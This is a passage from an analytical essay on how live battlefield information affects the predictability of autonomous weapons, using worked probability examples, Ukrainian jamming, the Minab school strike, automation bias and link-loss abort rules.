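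The public evidence on accuracy is mostly old. More than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. American special forces in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Yet during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. By 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was using Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

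Like Delta, Maven mainly informs people who then decide whether to attack. Nothing published shows whether either system has made an autonomous weapon's behaviour easier to foresee. The theoretical case that live information can do so is stronger, and can be worked through with numbers.

### Trumbull's school buses

In the Lieber Institute article, Trumbull imagines a loitering munition that attacks armoured vehicles. In tests, it recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10 per cent of school buses for them. The vehicle numbers below are illustrative.

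Suppose a group of autonomous weapons attacks everything it identifies as an armoured vehicle. It correctly identifies 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes 10 per cent of school buses for them. If it encounters 20 armoured vehicles and 2 buses, it will attack 19.8 armoured vehicles and 0.2 buses on average, so 1 per cent of its attacks will hit buses. If it encounters 2 armoured vehicles and 20 buses in another area, it will attack 1.98 armoured vehicles and 2 buses on average, so about 50 per cent of its attacks will hit buses.

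The machine and its error rates are the same in both areas, but no commander could reasonably treat the two launches alike. To keep attacks on buses to 1 per cent or less of the total, there must be about ten armoured vehicles for every bus. A commander cannot tell from the test results alone whether an area meets this ratio, but might find out by sending a reconnaissance drone.

A user who knows only that the group spends equal time in each area should forecast a 9 per cent chance that any given attack will hit a bus. This forecast has an average Brier score of 0.083, where lower is better. Knowing which area an attack is in lowers the average to 0.050. Most of the improvement comes from the second area, where the forecast rises from 9 to about 50 per cent and the score falls from 0.42 to 0.25. But someone with no information who always forecasts 50 per cent would also score 0.25. Live information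 is useful in the second area because it shows the commander that the area is dangerous, which is a reason not to launch, but it does not show which attacks will hit a bus.

Trumbull suggests less drastic measures, such as flying at night and keeping away from schools. At night a school bus is very unlikely to be carrying children and is usually in a school car park, so the operator can program the weapon to stay at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) away from schools. If 19 of the 20 buses in the second area are parked at a school and both armoured vehicles are elsewhere, the share of attacks on buses falls from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. In a town, the operator could also use a smaller warhead to protect people near a correctly identified target.

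These measures work only if designers have given operators a way to set them, which is why Trumbull addresses the article partly to designers. Flying at night protects children more than it protects buses, and an empty school bus is still a civilian object. The 10 per cent error rate may not hold at night if the testers measured it in daylight.

Most of this needs only a map and a clock. Live information becomes important when people depart from their routine. If a town is evacuating residents by bus, the buses may be full and on the road at midnight, and a commander who relies on the school timetable will make the danger worse.

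### Adding a second sensor

Another way to protect the buses is to have the weapons attack only vehicles that a second sensor also accepts. Suppose the second sensor accepts 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and 10 per cent of school buses. If the two sensors err independently, a bus passes both 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. In the area with 20 buses, the weapons attack an average of 0.2 buses and 2 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 1.88 armoured vehicles, so about 10 per cent of attacks hit buses.

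But both sensors may misidentify the same buses. The second sensor then rejects none of the buses that the first accepted, and the weapons still attack two of them. The share rises slightly, to 52 per cent, because the second sensor rejects a few armoured vehicles.

| Attacks that hit buses | 20 armoured vehicles, 2 buses | 2 armoured vehicles, 20 buses |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 50% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 0.1% | 10% |
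| Two sensors, half of the first one's errors shared | 0.5% | 35% |
| Two sensors, all errors shared | 1% | 52% |

Sensors are more likely to share errors if they respond to similar features. A camera and a heat sensor might both react to a long, box-shaped vehicle with a warm engine at one end, while a microphone that detects the sound of tank tracks would probably make different mistakes. Two classifiers may also share errors if their developers trained them on the same pictures.

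As with the drones that attacked a radar, testing each sensor separately cannot reveal whether both make the same errors, so testers have to show both sensors the same buses. If each sensor misidentifies about one bus in ten, both should misidentify about one out of 100 buses when their errors are independent, and about ten when their errors coincide completely.

A shared map can have the same weakness. If two headquarters each report a howitzer at the edge of a wood, the commander may think the reports confirm each other, although both may come from the same drone operator. Systems such as Delta and Maven therefore need to record where each piece of information came from. Jagarlamudi and colleagues include this under "completeness", meaning that data should come with whatever people need to check them, such as the time and the reliability of the source.

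### What live feeds leave uncertain

Live information reduces uncertainty about the weapon's surroundings. It can show roughly how many buses and armoured vehicles are in the area, whether the target has moved, where friendly troops are and what the weather is like. Anyone who also knows the weapon's error rates in those conditions can forecast its attacks much better.

Live information about an area does not show how the weapon will respond to objects unlike any in its tests. Suppose the second area contains 2 armoured vehicles and, instead of buses, 20 farm machines of an untested type. The weapon might attack none of the farm machines or all of them, so they could account for anywhere from 0 to 91 per cent of its attacks. A perfect count of the farm machines would not narrow this range, though a careful commander who knew they were there could keep the weapon away from them.

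Maven ran into this problem in 2022. Manson says in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the Americans began supporting Ukraine with algorithms that were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. The military already had satellite images of the area, but it helped to collect more images and have companies retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. Probasco similarly describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

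Live feeds can reduce uncertainty about the machine over time, because their video can be used to train the next version of its software. Delta's archive serves this purpose. But the improvement comes from changing the software, so people who relied on the old version's error rates need error rates for the new version.

Some American planners hope that good knowledge of the surroundings can make up for a weak classifier. Manson describes an argument that, in a war with China, commercial ships and small civilian boats would have time to leave a defined box of sea. Everything still inside would be an enemy, so an algorithm that could detect an object but not identify it might be good enough. This resembles Trumbull's reasoning but goes much further. The forecast depends almost entirely on the claim that the box contains no civilians, which somebody has to keep checking. Manson adds that the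 attackers would have to be very careful about their own vessels.

A live feed can make a weapon less predictable if it goes to the weapon instead of the user. A munition that receives new target data in flight may hit more howitzers, but the user can no longer predict its route or search area from the launch settings. For the weapon to remain predictable, the user has to see the same data or set limits that incoming messages cannot change.

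### Why better prediction makes judgement more important

Even if a commander knew for certain that 10 per cent of attacks would hit buses, the commander would still have to decide whether that was acceptable, because no sensor can determine it. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, a Brookings Institution essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) build a general argument on this distinction between forecasting and deciding.

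Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as what kind of vehicle is in a picture. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, such as how many targets it is worth losing to avoid attacking one bus. Machine learning has made prediction easier. They expect this to make human judgement more valuable, because somebody has to decide what to do about each additional prediction.

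An exception is when people can specify their judgement in advance. If a commander can define exactly when to attack, machines can carry out many attacks based on that single decision. The user of an autonomous munition does this by setting a target type, an area and a time limit. Goldfarb and Lindsay think such cases are rare in war, because the data are usually poor and the decisions difficult.

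| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Automation works well, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

An autonomous weapon instructed to attack armoured vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings belongs in the top right of this table. The instruction is precise, but the weapon may have too little data to follow it correctly. Live feeds could move the weapon left by supplying more data. They could also move it down, because a commander who learns that there are buses in the area can no longer treat the instruction as a clear goal.

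The essay predates the large language models that now suggest courses of action to Maven's users, so machines now do more of the planning than it describes. This does not undermine its main argument, because a program that ranks ten possible strikes still depends on somebody's view of what a good strike is. A more serious problem is that judgement can become more valuable without anyone exercising more of it. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Probasco reports that army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people split these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

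Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that judgement will get harder to exercise. They expect that junior soldiers will have to exercise it too, and will need to understand local politics, assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and sometimes repair the software. An army that buys better sensors but does not train them to do this may find more targets without getting better at choosing among them.

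They also expect enemies to adapt. If a commander uses Trumbull's weapon only where there are many armoured vehicles and few buses, the enemy can drive its vehicles into towns. The live map may then be completely accurate, but it will show the commander that almost every target is surrounded by civilians.

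## When live information is cut off, late, false or too much

An accurate live map is useful only if it reaches somebody who can still change the attack. Armies want autonomous weapons most where jamming cuts communications, because a weapon that needs no operator can keep working there. But the same jamming stops outside sensor data from reaching the weapon and the weapon's video from reaching its user. The information meant to make the weapon predictable therefore tends to be missing where armies most want to use the weapon.

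### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that jamming cut the accuracy of the Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. If these are hit rates, a gunner needed 49 shells instead of three for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit. A gunner who did not know about the jamming and still forecast a 70 per cent chance of a hit with each shell would have had an average Brier score of about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent.

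Small drones had a similar problem. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, quotes a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian team until early 2025 and found standard models "highly susceptible" to jamming. Since then, AI guidance has let many drones finish an attack after the operator loses contact. It was added on a large scale to short-range quadcopters in 2025, then in 2026 to fixed-wing drones that hit supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Ukraine builds millions of these quadcopters and tens of thousands of these fixed-wing drones each year, but production totals do not show how many attacks are completed without contact with the operator.

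In most of these attacks a person has already picked the target, and Kostiuk and colleagues find that people still control lethal decisions on most of the front. A user who loses the link in the last seconds misses much less information than one who loses it before a search begins.

Armies can also avoid jamming without any autonomy, by controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind it. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reported in September that such drones made up 70 per cent of the National Guard's drones, up from about a fifth. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gave much lower figures in April, 32 per cent for Ukraine and 24 per cent for Russia, but the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces. These drones weaken the central objection at short range, because the operator keeps both the video and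 the controls. The objection still holds deeper behind the front, because a drone cannot trail a cable for 150 miles.

Jamming can block a weapon's signals without stopping the weapon, as an attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 showed. According to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, one jamming system over the city blocks satellite navigation and another blocks radio control. Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser, said that Russia was therefore hitting Kyiv practically "at random" with drones that guide themselves. The day's attacks killed at least nine people, injured 49 and damaged the German embassy.

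Beskrestnov described the strikes as they looked from the ground. Russia may have foreseen more about them than he could tell, or may not have cared what they hit. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this does not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. She also reports that analysts warn Russia is using daytime attacks to train and calibrate autonomous systems. If so, the systems' behaviour may soon change again.

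The effect of jamming can also change quickly. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reported in December that Russian guided bombs had become significantly more accurate during the year despite Ukrainian jamming. Kostiuk and colleagues describe Russian navigation receivers with better antennas that ordinary jamming largely fails to disrupt. A commander who relies on last year's figures for a weapon under jamming may badly overestimate or underestimate how well it will perform.

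### How quickly information goes out of date

Suppose a drone spots a vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour and then loses sight of it. If the vehicle can drive in any direction at speed *v*, after time *t* it is somewhere inside a circle with radius *vt* and area π(*vt*)². Doubling the delay quadruples the area. The last column of the table shows how long the howitzer munition, which scans half a square kilometre a minute, would take to search the circle.

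| Delay | Furthest distance | Possible area | Time to search it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.33 km | 0.35 km² | 42 seconds |
| 1 minute | 0.67 km | 1.4 km² | 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 70 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 4 hours 40 minutes |

These times assume the vehicle stops when the search begins. If it keeps going, after 30 seconds the circle is growing by 1.4 square kilometres a minute, nearly three times as fast as the munition can scan.

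Roads make the problem easier. On a single road, the vehicle must be somewhere on a 6.7-kilometre stretch after five minutes, which the munition can fly along in four minutes. Each junction adds another stretch to search.

Faster software reduces the delay only slightly when most of the delay is flying time. Suppose a munition needs ten minutes to reach the area and an analyst needs one minute to confirm what the drone saw. A program that does the analyst's job in two seconds cuts the area where the target could be by only 17 per cent. If the munition is already circling one minute away, the same program cuts that area by 73 per cent.

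Delay also makes it harder for a commander to know where civilians are. Somebody walking at five kilometres an hour covers 42 metres in 30 seconds and 417 metres in five minutes. To be sure that nobody on foot is within 50 metres of the explosion, a user whose picture is 30 seconds old needs it to show nobody within 92 metres of the target. If the picture is five minutes old, that distance grows to 467 metres, which rules out most targets near a village.

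Sofia and colleagues write that in systems of this kind, correctness depends on timeliness. A report that was true when the drone sent it can be false by the time somebody acts on it.

### Decoys and false signals

Users can at least notice when a feed has gone dead. False information is harder to detect, and it can make them more confident.

Suppose a munition attacks 90 per cent of the howitzers it encounters and 60 per cent of the decoys. If the enemy sets out three decoys for each real gun, two thirds of the attacks will hit decoys. A live map built from similar cameras may show four howitzers for every one that exists, so the commander expects a good result and sends more munitions. Attacks on decoys waste munitions, and near houses they can also kill people for no military gain.

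An enemy can also send false navigation signals (spoofing). This threatens the limits that users set before launch, because a munition can stay inside its search box only if its position estimate is accurate. If false signals shift that estimate by three kilometres along the long side of the six-by-five-kilometre box, half of the ground the munition searches will be outside the box, but its software will record that it stayed inside.

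### Old intelligence and the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American attack hit a primary school in Minab. Iranian state media said it killed at least 168 children and 14 teachers. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. The US military investigated, but the Pentagon had not released the findings when members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The public's knowledge of the cause comes from people who described the inquiry to journalists.

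In KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, two of them said the intended target was a neighbouring facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They said US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) added that investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command.

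Later reports suggest that people had a chance to catch the error. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), citing CNN, says that the Pentagon's targeting software contained repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation of the unreleased review. It lists old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as further causes, and puts the number of children killed at 123 or more. The evidence for old data is stronger than the evidence for the role of AI, because several outlets reported the old data from their own sources.

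The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to a place that people have chosen, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. They seem to have gone where their users sent them. The weapon's actions were predictable, but its users did not foresee the effects because they were wrong about what was at the target. Livingstone reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The same error could lead users to place a munition's search box over a school.

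A recent picture might have prevented the strike, so the case also supports the argument for fresh information. But live feeds do not automatically replace old records. A map can combine a drone's position from two seconds ago with a building's label from years ago, and the two look equally current unless the software marks their age. In Minab, according to the CNN report, the software warned its users, but they went ahead with the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions, the legal duty described earlier.

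### Too much information

More feeds can make it harder to find the important facts. Suppose that each hour, software watching 20 video streams correctly reports ten real targets and raises one false alarm per stream. One alarm in three is real, and one person checking them all has two minutes for each. An army then adds 180 streams over quieter ground, which have the same false alarm rate but show just two more real targets an hour. Now 12 of the 212 alarms are real, about 6 per cent, and the same person has 17 seconds to check each one.

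One result is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flying task in which people monitored instruments. Some of them also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, its users noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people without an aid. When the aid made a recommendation that the other instruments showed to be wrong, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

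If reviewers of a targeting program behaved the same way, and 20 of the program's 200 proposed targets were wrong, they would approve about 13 of the wrong ones. The real figure could be much lower, because the experiment did not use trained weapon crews and no lives depended on its participants. But the participants had reliable instruments that contradicted the aid. A reviewer with 17 seconds and one blurred image has less to check against, which could make the figure higher. So could a second task, which Tatasciore and colleagues found made people more inclined to agree with software.

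Wood and colleagues distinguish between programs that process intelligence and programs that recommend targets. Both can make the same mistake, but a recommendation lets people hand the program the decision to kill as well as the analysis. How a program presents its recommendation can also incline people to accept it before they examine the evidence.

Too many alarms can teach people to ignore them all, so an army cannot fix this problem by adding more warnings. In the Minab case, part of the problem may have been that officials had seen the warning about old intelligence so often that it no longer seemed important.

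Connecting more systems also creates more ways for information to fail. If a strike depends on ten systems that each work 98 per cent of the time and fail independently, all ten work only 82 per cent of the time. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that a force's own jammers can interrupt its communications and collapse its networks. They also criticise Ukraine for depending on a single provider of satellite links, Starlink, whose signal ground robots lose under trees. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported in October that Starlink disruptions threatened Ukraine's progress in shooting down jet-powered drones.

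Backups reduce this danger if they do not share a weak point, but sensors often do share one. Backups also have to carry the same information as the system they replace, and the Patriot crew's radio relay in 2003 did not.

### Brenner on surprise

In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that armies will still face surprises even if better AI sorts all this information. One reason is that the data that matter are often missing, secret or deliberately false, and AI helps opponents produce more false data. Training AI on history also encourages the belief that an enemy will not do what it has never done. In 1962 the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, partly because it had never done such a thing before.

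People can also have the data and refuse to believe them. In 1973, Israel's chief of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. Brenner also cites the strategist Michael Handel's paradox that the riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, which makes it less risky.

More fundamentally, the argument is that the future is not yet settled. Governments react to each other's forecasts, so a forecast can change what it predicts. Brenner accepts that AI can improve warnings by hours or days, but expects warnings to "remain probabilistic and subject to error".

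The Cuban example only partly supports this, because more data did correct the analysts' mistake. The mistake lasted until a new U-2 flight supplied the photographs they lacked. The 1973 example is better evidence that data alone are not enough.

Brenner writes about strategic decisions, and in a longer article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), he also expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting. It is much easier to predict whether a howitzer will still be in a field in 30 seconds than whether a government will start a war. His point about reactions still applies to weapons, because howitzer crews will move into the woods once they learn that a munition works only in open ground. With live information, commanders can expect to be wrong for less time, but an enemy who is trying to surprise them will sometimes succeed.

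### Sensors on the weapon itself

One reply to the central objection is that a weapon can carry its own sensors. Radio jamming does not block a camera's view, although smoke and fog can. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russian drones can navigate using stored images of the terrain, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals. The same method could let the howitzer munition detect a false satellite signal and stay inside its box. The weapon can use stored images to work out its location, but not to find out who is on the ground that day.

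The weapon also needs enough computing power on board. Jagarlamudi and colleagues note that remote machines may process their data on board or in the cloud. If the classifier runs on a distant server, the weapon cannot interpret its camera images when the link is jammed.

How much predictability the weapon's own sensors restore depends on what the user decided before the link failed. If an operator picks a vehicle on screen and loses contact 20 seconds before impact, the operator still knows the intended target, and a person on foot can have walked only about 28 metres since the last picture. In this case, the sensors replace most of what the link provided and make the weapon more effective.

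When a munition searches for its own target with no link to its user, its sensors may make it more accurate, but none of what they detect reaches the user, who can foresee the attack only from tests and earlier intelligence. Wood and colleagues question whether some weapons have learned from enough examples. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can reportedly lock on to fixed targets in an emergency without an operator, using software trained on more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate is less than ten hours of film. The comparison is a little unfair, since consecutive film frames are almost identical and the developers probably chose varied ones. But the number of frames is little evidence of reliability either way, and a buyer would need test results.

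### Aborting when the link fails

Designers can also make a weapon break off its attack when it loses contact. Directive 3000.09 similarly restricts semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications degrade or fail, such a weapon must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected, though it may still finish an attack on one that the operator did select.

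The directive has no matching rule for autonomous weapons, which can attack without a link. They fall under the general requirement to finish an attack within the intended time and area, or else break off or get an operator's input. Without a link, a weapon still within those limits may continue, but one that cannot keep to them must break off because no operator can give input.

To compare the rules, suppose that of every 100 munitions under supervision, 70 hit a howitzer and one hits a wrong object. Without supervision, 70 hit a howitzer and five hit a wrong object. Jamming cuts the link on 60 of 100 flights. On 30 of those 60, the operator has picked the target before the link is cut, and the munitions do as well as supervised ones.

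| Rule when the link fails | Hits per 100 launches | Wrong attacks | Wrong attacks per 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep searching | 70 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Attack only a target already picked | 49 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Always abort | 28 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

On these figures, the directive's rule for semi-autonomous weapons is as safe per hit as always aborting, and it produces 21 more hits per 100 launches. The example slightly overstates the rule's safety because it leaves out cases where a civilian appears after the link fails and nobody can call off the attack.

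A weapon that always aborts when it loses its link is very predictable to its user, but also to the enemy, who can defeat it by jamming. If jamming cut the link on 95 flights out of 100, a munition that always aborted would hit only 3.5 times per 100 launches. The directive's rule would still give about 37 hits if operators had picked the target on half of the jammed flights. If jamming began before anybody could pick a target, the rule would give no more hits than always aborting, and it reduces hits the most in the places where armies want autonomy.

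Designers have to decide what counts as a lost link, since radio contact often drops for a second or two. One solution is to give each permission to attack an expiry time based on how fast the scene can change. Thirty seconds might be reasonable where the operator can see 92 clear metres around the target. Designers also have to choose what the weapon does after aborting. Flying home uses range, and crashing with a live warhead moves the danger elsewhere, so the user needs to know in advance which it will do.

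An abort rule triggered by signal loss does not help against false information, because the weapon still receives a signal and does not stop. The weapon could compare independent sources, such as satellite navigation and stored terrain images, and abort when they disagree. Sofia and colleagues want trials of jamming-resistant connections to begin in 2026 and 2027, which suggests that much of the civilian technology they hope to adapt has not yet been proven against an enemy.

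### Narrower missions

If a weapon has to work without live information, its users can give it a task that requires less of that information by limiting the area and duration of its operation. These limits also matter in law. They work without a communications link, and an enemy cannot jam a timer that enforces the limit on duration.

Shortening a search can, however, make a weapon less likely to find its target. The howitzer munition searches 20 of its box's 30 square kilometres in 40 minutes, so it has a 67 per cent chance of passing over a howitzer that stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the box. Cutting the search to 10 minutes reduces that chance to 17 per cent. It also improves predictability less than it might seem to, because the photographs are already 40 minutes old when the search begins. Their greatest age falls only from 80 minutes to 50.

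Fresher photographs or a launch point closer to the target would help more. If a drone photographed the box two minutes before launch and the munition took three minutes to arrive, a ten-minute search would end when the pictures were 15 minutes old. This requires a working reconnaissance link until launch, but not afterwards. Jamming around the target might not prevent it if the drone can photograph the area and carry the pictures back.

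Choosing a suitable place limits the munition's usefulness less than shortening its search does. In an empty training area, a stretch of open sea or a front line that civilians left months ago, the presence of civilians changes slowly, so information about them stays useful for longer. Friendly troops can still move in, and somebody has to keep them out until the munition's time runs out. In a town, where buses, families and ambulances move every few minutes, any limit strict enough to make up for the missing feed would leave the munition no worthwhile chance of finding a howitzer.
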